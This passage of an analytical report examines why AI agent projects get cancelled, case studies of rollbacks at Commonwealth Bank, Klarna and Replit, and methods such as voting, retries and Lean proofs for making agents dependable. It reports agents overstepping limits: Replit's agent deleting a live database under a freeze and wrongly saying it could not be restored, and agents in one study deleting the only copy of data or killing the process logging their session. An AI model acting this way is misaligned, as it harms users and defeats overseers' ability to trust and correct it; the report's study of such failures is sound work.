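But the firm should also cancel the project if the agent succeeds 90% of the time and there are only 800 tasks a year, because it then saves $44,000. A survey would record the same reason for both cancellations, even though a better agent would have made the first project worth keeping, while even a perfect agent would have given the second a net saving of only $2,000 a year.

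Gartner's release attributes the lack of value to both kinds of problem. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that models lacked the maturity to "follow nuanced instructions over time", which is partly a complaint about reliability. She also said that many projects did not need an agent. The third stated reason, inadequate risk controls, is probably the most closely related to reliability, since a firm needs fewer controls if its agent rarely does harm. The opening of the news report in Cyprus Mail (2025) mentions only the other two, costs and unclear value.

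Tilo (2026), in *Why are your AI projects failing?*, reports on a survey by Latch, a vendor, about AI projects that fell short. Only 8% of respondents said the technology was not capable enough. As the main reason, 27% cited inaccurate, incomplete or unavailable information, 17% cited a system that didn't understand how the work is done, and 13% cited a failure to connect with existing business systems. Latch groups these three as a "context" problem, which accounts for 57% of the cases.

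However, a system that misunderstands the work is unreliable from its owner's point of view. Counting that answer as a technology problem would raise the technology share from 8% to 25%. Some cases of missing information may belong there too, since a dependable agent would notice the gap and ask. New employees also lack context, and asking questions is considered part of their job.

*AI projects stalling because organisations aren't data-ready* (Page, 2026) describes a similar survey by Iron Mountain, a company that stores and manages information. More than 86% of the companies had experienced delays or cancellations in the past year because of concerns about data, and 38% of these were significant delays or complete cancellations. The figures combine delays with cancellations, so they don't show how many projects ended. Iron Mountain's finding that the trouble lies in companies' information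 also suits its own business, while Latch recommends "capturing" how employees work. Both diagnoses may be right, but neither survey is a neutral test of whether agents are reliable enough.

Other evidence suggests that reliable agents would still not be enough. Forrester's 2026 report, as quoted by Ensono, says that the main barrier to wider use is proving value and that pilots rarely deliver the required impact even when they succeed technically. For instance, an agent can save every employee half an hour a day without the firm earning more or employing fewer people. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing technology leaders thought vendors' agents fell short of the business performance the vendors had promised, but half of respondents also said their own organisation was not technically ready to deploy agents.

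Forrester also describes a "trust tax", which is the need for a firm to log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor. Better agents would reduce this burden only if auditors accepted a good track record as a reason to ask for less. If auditors want the same log however rarely an agent fails, the burden comes more from accountability than from unreliability.

Analysts' explanations for cancelled projects have changed somewhat as agents have improved. In a 2025 release, Gartner blamed the models, among other things. By 2026, Forrester thought the technology was ready but firms were not. This fits the view that unreliability only delays delegation and that organisational problems become the next obstacle. It is weak evidence, though, because the two firms may have disagreed all along, and both sell advice on how to prepare.

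Unreliability does not always end a project. Of the respondents in Latch's survey whose organisations used AI automation, 73% said a person had to correct, redo or finish its work at least sometimes, and 29% said often or very often. These organisations were still using the automation, and their staff had apparently taken on the extra work, so the main effect of unreliability was to keep people involved.

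### Failure rates of earlier technology

Other technology projects also fail often, which makes a 40% cancellation rate weaker evidence against agents. The Standish Group's *CHAOS Report* (1994) found that firms cancelled 31% of software projects before completion and finished only 16% on time, within budget and with all the planned features. Later researchers criticised its definitions, partly because a useful project counts as troubled if somebody underestimated its cost.

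Robotic process automation is a closer comparison. It uses software "robots" that follow fixed rules to copy data between programs and fill in forms, often in the same back offices where firms now try agents. *Get ready for robots* (2016), by the consultancy EY, put the failure rate of first projects at 30% to 50%. These robots do the same thing each time, so the inconsistency seen in language models can't have caused these failures. The robots can still break when somebody changes a screen or a form, which is a lack of robustness. Firms can also choose the wrong process to automate.

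Gartner estimated that revenue from this software grew by 63% in 2018 despite those failures. This suggests that a technology can spread even when many early projects fail.

Other kinds of AI projects seem to fail at least as often as Gartner expects agent projects to. In a 2024 Gartner survey of 644 people, only 48% of AI projects on average reached production, and moving from prototype to production took eight months. A RAND study from the same year, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed*, cites estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects.

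These rates are not directly comparable, because "failed" can mean cancelled, late, unprofitable or never used, and looser definitions generally produce higher figures. Still, Gartner's forecast is within the ordinary range for new business technology, so even if it comes true, that alone would not show that agents have a special problem.

### How use can grow while projects end

A count of cancellations gives every project the same weight, although a few projects may do most of the work. Suppose firms are running 100 agent projects, of which 60 are in regular use and handle 1,000 tasks a week each, and 40 are pilots that handle 50 each. If firms cancel all 40 pilots, they end 40% of the projects but only about 3% of the agents' work (2,000 of 62,000 weekly tasks). Gartner described most agentic projects in 2025 as early experiments or proofs of concept, so assuming that workloads differ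 this way may be more realistic than treating all projects as equal.

Ending 40 of 100 equal-sized projects need not reduce total use. The remaining 60 make up for the loss if each grows by 67%, or about 23% a year from June 2025 to the end of 2027. If the remaining projects double in size instead, total use rises by 20%. If firms also start 50 new projects of the original size, it rises by 70%.

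In Gartner's 2025 survey, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. If all of those did, about 77% would have tried agents. If 40% of them then gave up on agents altogether, about 46% would still be using them, almost three times the original share. This assumption is harsher than the forecast of cancelled projects, since a firm that cancels one project often keeps another.

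Budgets also suggest that firms have postponed some projects rather than abandoned them. Forrester (2025) predicted that companies would defer a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending to 2027 as finance chiefs demanded evidence of returns. Forrester also found that 82% of technology decision-makers expected larger budgets for 2027. Those budgets cover more than AI, so the expected increase doesn't prove that the deferred spending will return.

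Even if cancellations reduce the use of agents, a cancelled project directly reduces autonomy only if the agent was acting without review, or soon would have been. Ending a pilot in which a person approved every action removes very little autonomy. Autonomy also does not fall if the firm replaces a cancelled agent with a better one that has the same or wider permissions. Firms may also cancel their weakest projects first, in which case the remaining agents would on average deserve more freedom than before.

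Cancellation counts can also understate how much unreliability holds agents back. They leave out firms that never start a project because they distrust agents. In Gartner's webinar poll, 31% of attendees were waiting or unsure, and some of their organisations may have been waiting for more dependable agents. The counts also leave out firms that keep their agent but add an approval step.

A survey of how much freedom organisations plan to give agents is more informative about agents' autonomy than a survey of cancelled projects. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people who lead IT applications at organisations with at least 250 employees. It found that 75% had piloted or deployed some form of AI agent, or were doing so, but only 15% were at least considering agents that need no human oversight. Many of the organisations were therefore trying agents with no plans to leave them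 unsupervised, and they could have continued all their projects without removing supervision. The 15% figure may be out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since then.

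## Reported rollbacks and what replaced the agents

Gartner's survey shows how much freedom organisations were willing to give agents in 2025, but not what they do after an AI system fails. The evidence on that comes from a few well-known cases, of which the best documented are a bank's call centre, a payment company's customer service and a coding agent that deleted a live database. All three organisations kept the AI system, and about a year later they were giving AI at least as much work as before.

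### Commonwealth Bank's call centre

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put a "voice bot" on its phone line for customer enquiries. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot worked out what each caller wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist. In late July the bank put 45 customer service jobs under review. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

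Staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to union members, reports that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and let the 45 employees stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. In Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, a spokesperson acknowledged that the bank should have assessed more thoroughly how many people it needed. The union adds that management had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

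The bank withdrew the job cuts and kept the bot. The bot's claimed effect was small, a drop of 2,000 calls a week. Microsoft, which supplies the bank's contact-centre software, reports 50,000 phone calls a day, which is at least 250,000 a week. The drop is less than 1% of that, so a slight rise in demand would cancel it out. The 45 jobs were about 2% of the 2,400 contact-centre staff that Information Age reports. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different dates and the bot may also have shortened calls.

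None of this shows that the bot was bad at its task. Even if it had always chosen the right specialist, people would still have had to answer the calls. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* links the reversal to an increase in calls after the bot was introduced. Unreliability would be part of the cause if callers were ringing back because the bot had failed them, but calls may have risen for other reasons. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the union credits pressure from employees for the reversal. On the available evidence, the bank misjudged how many staff it would need, and this led to a labour dispute.

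By mid-2026 the bank was using AI more widely. According to Microsoft, a central agent interprets what a customer wants and passes the request to another AI system or a person. The platform handles more than two million conversations a month. In May 2026, about 84.6% of enquiries from customers who used self-service messaging were resolved within that channel. That figure comes from a vendor's case study and excludes phone calls, where the trouble had been. It is also unclear whether enquiries that customers gave up on count as resolved.

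CommBank lets AI improvise in only some conversations. Fraud disputes follow a fixed path, and the system hands sensitive conversations to a person, with an AI assistant suggesting replies. The bank's managers cite the need for trust and empathy, and fraud disputes are also regulated, so the bank might keep these limits even if its AI made fewer errors. CommBank says it also tells callers when they are dealing with AI and lets them choose another channel.

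The bank has meanwhile found new uses for agents. CommBank (2026) announced in April that it had deployed an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and generates rules to help intercept them. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports plans to extend the central routing agent to other parts of the bank.

The bank continued to cut jobs after saving 45. Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, reports about 120 further cuts after an earlier round of roughly 300, but links only six positions directly to automation. Changes in headcount, whether jobs are cut or saved, are therefore a poor measure of how much the bank trusts AI.

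### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. In its first month, the assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, or 2.3 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time employees. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he wanted customers always to have the option of talking to a person.

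The assistant's main weakness seems to have been its narrow range. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it, wrote that it repeated Klarna's documentation and quickly passed him to a person, but he praised it for not making things up. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and poor help with complicated questions.

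Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction, and later said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. The complaints and the scores can both be accurate. If the assistant handles password resets while people handle disputed payments, equal scores don't show that the assistant could handle the disputes.

Klarna's return to human service was smaller than the headlines suggested. When it announced the change, it had two new freelance agents. It had also never stopped using people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski on "the few thousand human agents" Klarna was already outsourcing, whom he hoped the new freelancers would eventually replace. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and Siemiatkowski soon ruled out mass rehiring, as ITPro reported.

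Six months later, Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved the company $60 million. Yet Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million. Active users had grown by 32%, so spending per user fell by about 10%. User growth may also explain much of the 22% increase in the assistant's workload, from the equivalent of 700 employees to 853. The assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries in both February 2024 and May 2025, which suggests that Klarna had not reduced its role or expanded it much.

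More recent figures point to wider use. Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?* repeats a company claim that the assistant now does the work of 1,000 people. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced a personal assistant that finds products and buys them for the user, initially with a waitlist. Spending a customer's money is more consequential than answering a question, so if the new assistant works as described, Klarna will have given AI more autonomy after its best-known retreat.

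Siemiatkowski blamed the poor service on Klarna's focus on cost. Leggett noted that the company pushed hardest for automation while preparing to go public, when a smaller wage bill would have looked good to investors. A better assistant would have prevented some of the complaints, but Klarna also chose to rely on one it could see was limited.

### Replit's deleted database

The Replit case is the clearest example of an agent failing at its task. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent in an experiment that lasted 12 days, according to NDTV. The project was under a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

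The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it, but a more trusting user might have left the data unrestored. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, since the agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was much easier to check.

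Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced several changes to the product:

- a separate database for development, so that work in progress would not touch live data;
- better tools for restoring an earlier version;
- a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not act.

These changes would limit the damage even if the agent were no better at following instructions. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that under the company's older system, an app in development and its published version shared one database. The freeze was an instruction to leave the live data alone, but evidently nothing in the software enforced it.

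In September, two months after the deletion, Replit's *Agent 3 Launch* (2025) introduced an agent that could work on its own for up to 200 minutes, testing its work in a browser and fixing the problems it found. According to a Replit press release, the limit was 20 minutes for the previous version and 2 minutes for the first. These are maximums from a company advertising its product, and typical runs may be much shorter.

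Replit's agent can now run for longer but has less freedom to take consequential actions, so its case counts as both an expansion and a rollback of autonomy. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot change the original. It can still alter the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and the change reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Before the change goes live, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy and waits for approval.

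The approval step could still fail. If a user renames a column but does not confirm the new name when publishing, Replit treats the old column as deleted and drops its data. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked few dangerous commands, especially after many prompts. Users may read Replit's warning more carefully, because it appears only at publication and describes the possible loss. Some older apps may still share one database between development and live use, so the separation would not protect them.

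### Operator, McDonald's and two chatbots

OpenAI's Operator also failed when it made a purchase without the user's confirmation, but Rabanser and colleagues do not cover what OpenAI changed afterwards, so the incident can't be counted as a rollback.

McDonald's did withdraw a system completely, ending its trial of AI ordering at drive-throughs after three years. Ivanova mentions an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets and an attempt to add bacon to ice cream. Customers could spot such errors at once, and the loss from each was small, but a drive-through handles so many orders that even minor errors become expensive. If a restaurant took 1,000 orders a day, the system got 10% of them wrong, and an employee needed two minutes to correct each one, the corrections would take more than three hours a day. The system only took orders, so McDonald's had few permissions it could remove without removing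 the system.

The Air Canada case involved a chatbot, although it is often cited as a failure by an AI agent. The bot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline refused to pay after he relied on it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the bot said. Restricting the bot's permissions would not have helped, because it had issued no refund and changed no booking. The remedies for a chatbot are better answers, a link to the official policy, or a person to ask.

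The ruling still matters for agents because it makes a firm pay for at least some of the losses customers would otherwise bear, which gives the firm a reason to check its agents' work more. The effect may be modest, since few customers go to a tribunal over a small sum. If one wrong answer in 50 leads to an $800 claim, a wrong answer costs the airline $16 on average, regardless of how much the customers who never complain lose.

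Rabanser and colleagues also cite a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. As with Air Canada's bot, the harm depended on somebody following the advice. Of these seven cases, only Replit's agent and Operator are clearly agents. Klarna's original assistant, as Orosz describes it, was close to a chatbot, and Commonwealth Bank's voice bot did little more than route calls. Most of the best-known "agent failures" are therefore weak evidence about how agents perform when they run for hours with access to important systems.

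### How the outcomes compare

Four of the seven cases involve a reported reversal. They can be sorted by what the organisation did to the AI system and to the people around it, and a case can belong in several columns.

| Case | Full withdrawal | Narrower permissions | Human approval restored or added | Human staff restored or kept | Newer system or wider use later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
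| Klarna | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replit | No | Yes | For database changes | No | Yes |
| McDonald's | Yes | No | No | Probably | Unclear |

Three of the four organisations kept their AI systems in service and later renewed or expanded their use of AI with a newer system. The fourth withdrew its system entirely. None of the four began requiring a person to approve everything the system did, perhaps because that would have removed most of the savings. Replit requires approval for only one kind of change.

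Fixed rules did not entirely replace an agent in any of these cases. Commonwealth Bank comes closest with its fixed path for fraud disputes, but AI still interprets the request and chooses the route. The bank had already been winding down an older chatbot in early 2024, and moved nearly 700 of the chatbot's topics to the newer AI platform. Microsoft does not mention any failure behind that change, so it looks like an ordinary upgrade.

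The later expansions fit the view that unreliability delays autonomy. All three organisations widened their use of AI within about a year of a public embarrassment. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to better models. Replit's main remedy was a change to the software around its agent. Klarna had more customers, and Commonwealth Bank had been developing its platform with Microsoft since early 2024, well before the dispute over jobs.

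Some restrictions also remained. Replit's agent still cannot write to the live database, even though newer versions can work for much longer. This is weak evidence of a lasting limit caused by unreliability, because the restriction hardly slows users down. They can build and test everything on the development database and publish when they are ready, so Replit would have little reason to lift the restriction even if the agent deleted live data only once in a million tasks. Commonwealth Bank would save more by lifting its restriction, because a person has to take over the sensitive conversations. If the bank keeps paying people for this work while AI systems become much better at it, that will be stronger evidence of a lasting limit.

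In most of the cases, people outside the team responsible for the AI system noticed the problem. Bank employees saw that calls were increasing, Lemkin found that his database was gone, and drive-through customers saw that their orders were wrong. Failures caught by a firm's own checks usually lead to no angry customers or news stories, so the well-known cases are not good evidence that firms are bad at monitoring their agents.

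### Why well-known cases are a biased sample

The same problem affects the choice of cases as a whole. Journalists report a deleted database or a reversal of job cuts, but few would write about a firm that switches off a mediocre agent or lets a good one send emails without approval. Both kinds of unreported change could be far more common than public failures.

For example, suppose that in one year 50 firms withdraw an agent after a public failure, 150 withdraw one quietly and 500 quietly give an agent more autonomy. If the press reports 80% of the public failures and 2% of the quiet changes, it will cover 43 withdrawals and 10 expansions of autonomy. Withdrawals then make up 81% of the coverage but only 29% of all changes. If in another year there are instead 500 quiet withdrawals and 150 expansions, the press will cover 50 withdrawals and 3 expansions. Withdrawals then make up 94% of the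 coverage and 79% of all changes. Readers would see mostly withdrawals in both years and could easily miss that most firms were moving towards autonomy in the first and away from it in the second.

Collections of AI incidents have the same bias when they rely on news reports. They also usually don't include how often people used the systems without trouble. If firms run three times as many agent tasks as the year before and the failure rate halves, the number of failures still rises by 50%. Incidents can therefore increase even as agents become more reliable.

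Reports of what happens after a failure have a different bias, because companies have more reason to announce a successful second attempt than another failure. Much of the information about Commonwealth Bank's recovery comes from Microsoft, which sells the bank its software, and Replit and Klarna are the main sources for their own progress. The three expansions may therefore be unusual even among organisations that failed publicly. All three companies had also invested heavily in AI or were selling it, and a small firm with one disappointing agent might give up.

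Labour disputes also distort the sample. Commonwealth Bank's employees had a union that could challenge the bank's figures before a tribunal. Without one, the bank might have cut the jobs, the remaining staff would have worked overtime, and few outsiders would have known that the forecast was wrong. Lists of companies that regretted replacing staff with AI can also include cases with little evidence that the AI failed. Information Age mentions in one sentence that the technology company IBM rehired staff after automating much of its human resources division, but does not identify a task at which the AI failed. A company can rehire because demand has grown or because it needs different skills.

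All the failures here date from 2025 or earlier, when models were much weaker, and three or four of the seven systems were little more than chatbots. The cases show that a firm can narrow an agent's permissions and extend its running time within a few months, but not how often that happens. A better study would select agents when firms first deploy them and record every later change to their permissions, including changes that nobody outside the firm noticed.

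## How checking, voting and retrying make agents dependable

After its agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit mostly changed the software around the agent. The same approach can make a system far more dependable than the agent inside it. Engineers can rerun the agent after a failure, check its work along the way, or have several copies vote on each step.

### Retrying and dividing a task

If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of completing a task ten times as long, which would take a human 100 hours. If a test can recognise a correct result and the agent starts from scratch after every failure, it needs 1,024 attempts on average.

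If the task is instead divided into ten parts of 10 hours, and each part is checked before the next one begins, each part takes two attempts on average. The whole task then takes about 20 part-attempts, which is as much work as two full attempts. The agent is no better than before, but after a failure it has to repeat only the current part.

Smaller parts waste less work but need more checks. With 100 parts of one hour each, the agent needs about 107 part-attempts, only 7% more work than a single run. But those attempts require 107 checks, compared with 20 for ten parts. If each check takes as much work as an hour of the agent's work, the total is equivalent to 220 hours for ten parts, 164 for 30 and 214 for 100.

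The gain is smaller if the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. On a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, the agent would complete the whole task in about one attempt in 16, so dividing it reduces the work by a factor of 8 instead of 512. Without checks between the parts, dividing the task would lower the agent's chance of completing it from 6% to 0.1%, because the agent would face the risky early stretch in each of the ten parts.

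All of this assumes that the check is accurate. If it passes one failed result in ten, each accepted part is right 91% of the time, and all ten are right only 39% of the time. If the agent retries the whole task instead of each part, the accepted result is right less than 1% of the time, because nearly every attempt fails and so nearly everything that passes is a failure the check missed. To get all ten parts right 91% of the time, the check can miss only one failure in a hundred.

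The task also has to divide into parts that will work together if each works on its own. Two pieces of software can each pass their own tests and still fail together because one puts the day first in dates and the other puts the month first. A retry is a fresh attempt only if the failed one had no lasting effects, which isn't the case when an agent has emailed the wrong customers.

### Voting

Voting can replace the check when several answers to the same question are easy to compare. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time at each step and its errors are independent. With three votes per step, the majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, so accuracy rises to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. The table shows what this does to a task of 100 steps:

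| Votes per step | Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 42% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 91% |

Nine votes cost nine times as much computing and turn an almost hopeless task into one that usually succeeds.

Voting requires more of the agent than checking does. With a perfect check, an agent that is right 1% of the time finds the right answer after 100 attempts on average. Voting works only if the agent gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If there are two possible answers and the agent picks the right one 40% of the time, taking the majority of three votes lowers its accuracy to 35%, and more votes lower it further.

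### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually solved it with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), and then their success rate fell to zero.

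The researchers gave each move to a separate call of the model. The call received the overall strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions, which the software passed on to the next call. At each step, the software kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

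1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The researchers used *k* = 3. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion steps, or a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. The system made every move correctly. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, because they estimated that the stronger proprietary models would cost more for the same dependability.

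The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At the same error rate, a lead of four instead of three would be enough for a billion steps. But the steps have to stay small, because two copies agree on a sequence of moves only if they agree on every move, which is rare for long sequences. By the researchers' formula, if the model is 99% accurate per move, asking for 100 moves per call would make the million-step task about twice as expensive, and asking for 1,000 would make it more than 10,000 times as expensive.

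The puzzle suits this method unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy that gives one right move for each position. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can come up with one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to divide the problem. The researchers call the results promising, but leave open whether important real problems can be divided into such small steps.

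The system ran for a million steps without human intervention, although no single agent had much autonomy. Each could propose only one move and saw nothing else. Meyerson and colleagues argue that such narrow roles make agents easier to confine and audit. A firm that built its systems this way could let them run unsupervised for very long periods without trusting any one agent with much.

### Proofs that a computer checks

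Formal proofs come closest to the ideal of a check that is accurate and needs few resources. Lean is a programming language in which people or agents can write a proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. A wrong attempt uses computing time but does not get into the finished proof.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group that helped build the platform for the project, describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could work on separate branches at the same time while the platform tracked which statements depended on which. If nobody had checked the theorems and each had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all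 29,500 were right would be less than one in a trillion.

An even larger project followed in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom, an AI company specialising in mathematics, directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The Lean proof is 43.1 million lines long and would take about four years to read at one line a second, eight hours a day.

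People still did some of the planning. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial blueprint that the team gave the agents and divides the finished proof into 100 milestones. The strict check also exposed human errors. Most were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published proofs. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team found another way to prove.

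Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. If an agent defined "simple group" wrongly, it could produce a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. A separate project led by researchers at Tsinghua University, which has formalised four theorems on the way to the same classification, ran into this problem. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) lists judging whether a translation is faithful to the original text as one of the project's main technical challenges. The project's system stops at doubtful cases and hands them to a person. Lean's check therefore reduces what people need to read from millions of lines of proof to the main statement and the definitions behind it.

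The same technique applies to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Such proofs used to take experts years. The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such testing checks only the inputs tried, while a proof covers every input within its limits. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

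EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of computer running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, but they may still give wrong answers. For example, an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy such a proof.

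These projects would have taken people years or decades. On their own, the best models succeed half the time at tasks that take people about a working week. So with a good enough check, agents can do very long tasks before they become reliable at them. This supports the view that unreliability only delays delegation, at least for work that a computer can check.

### What a passing result can hide

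Most tests are much weaker than a proof checker, and they usually check only the final result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the steps before that result in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. AI judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs into types.

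Mistakes came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3% of the time in software work and 5% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40% and 58%. Hard tasks probably account for some of this, since they produce more mistakes throughout, but it is still a reason to check between steps and not only at the end. The last step is also a poor guide to whether a run failed, since it looked correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs.

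Feedback from the environment seems to matter more than whether the agent notices its mistake. In software work, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but solved about three-quarters of those tasks, because a failing test or an error message led them to correct the mistake. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved fewer than a fifth. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that did not. Rahman and colleagues describe these results as directional because the samples are smaller, and the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

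Some runs passed the final test after doing serious harm. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of an experiment. In another, it killed the process that was recording its own session. The study's two AI judges disagreed about how common this was. They found irreversible, destructive actions in between 3 and 14 of the approximately 1,150 runs that had solved their task, or about 0.3% to 1.2%. If every such action caused a $100,000 loss, the average loss per accepted result would be between about $260 and $1,200, which is more than the $95 per task that the firm in the earlier example saved by using an agent.

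These actions were hard to catch. One of the judges flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and a simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of them. The human annotators had marked 54% of them as correct steps, because they were judging progress on the task, and deleting a directory doesn't necessarily hinder progress. A firm that wants to prevent such harm needs to test for it separately or set permissions that make the action impossible. The models that did the software and terminal tasks, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and the best recent models commit far fewer violations in the Princeton tests.

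### Models as checkers

A firm can ask another model to review a run when no automatic test exists. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges. The best found the exact first mistake in 27% of the faulty software runs and 32% of the faulty terminal runs. On the much shorter science runs, the best reached 63%. Finding the exact step is a strict standard, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in almost half of the software runs.

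A firm deciding whether to accept a result mainly needs to know whether the run went wrong at all. The judges did better at this, but not well enough to replace a person. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs, but also more than half of the sound ones. Of the runs it approved, 71% were sound, compared with 49% of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the faulty runs. Both models now have more capable successors, which may be better judges.

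Training helped a great deal. Rahman and colleagues used their labels to train Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, a single attempt succeeded 81.8% of the time. Choosing the attempt Scout rated highest out of several raised the success rate to 90.2%, which cuts failures almost in half. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, reached only 84.3% when it chose from the same attempts.

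The gains elsewhere were small. Success rose from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis, a field that Scout's training had not covered, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 set the 75.6% baseline with single attempts, but Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% of the same software tasks in one attempt, so Scout's advantage over the best single agent was only 1.2 percentage points. Scout did best on terminal tasks, which supplied most of its training data. A firm may therefore need labelled failures from its own kind of work before a small checker becomes useful, and collecting those labels takes people's time.

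Choosing among attempts can't help when all of them fail. If five attempts at a Terminal-Bench task each had an independent 82% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Scout scored only 90.2%, so either it often passed over a successful attempt or some tasks had no successful attempt to choose.

### When copies make the same mistake

Voting, retrying and review by a second model lose much of their value when errors are shared. Copies of one model have the same training, so if the wording of an instruction misleads one copy, it is likely to mislead the others.

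Even a few shared errors limit how much voting can help. If all the copies give the same wrong answer on 1% of steps, no number of votes can raise the chance of 100 correct steps above 37%. Shared errors also weaken review by a copy. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time, and a reviewer catches 90% of the failures it does not share and none of those it does. After review, 1% of the results are still wrong if the reviewer shares none of the agent's failures, and 5.5% are wrong if it shares half.

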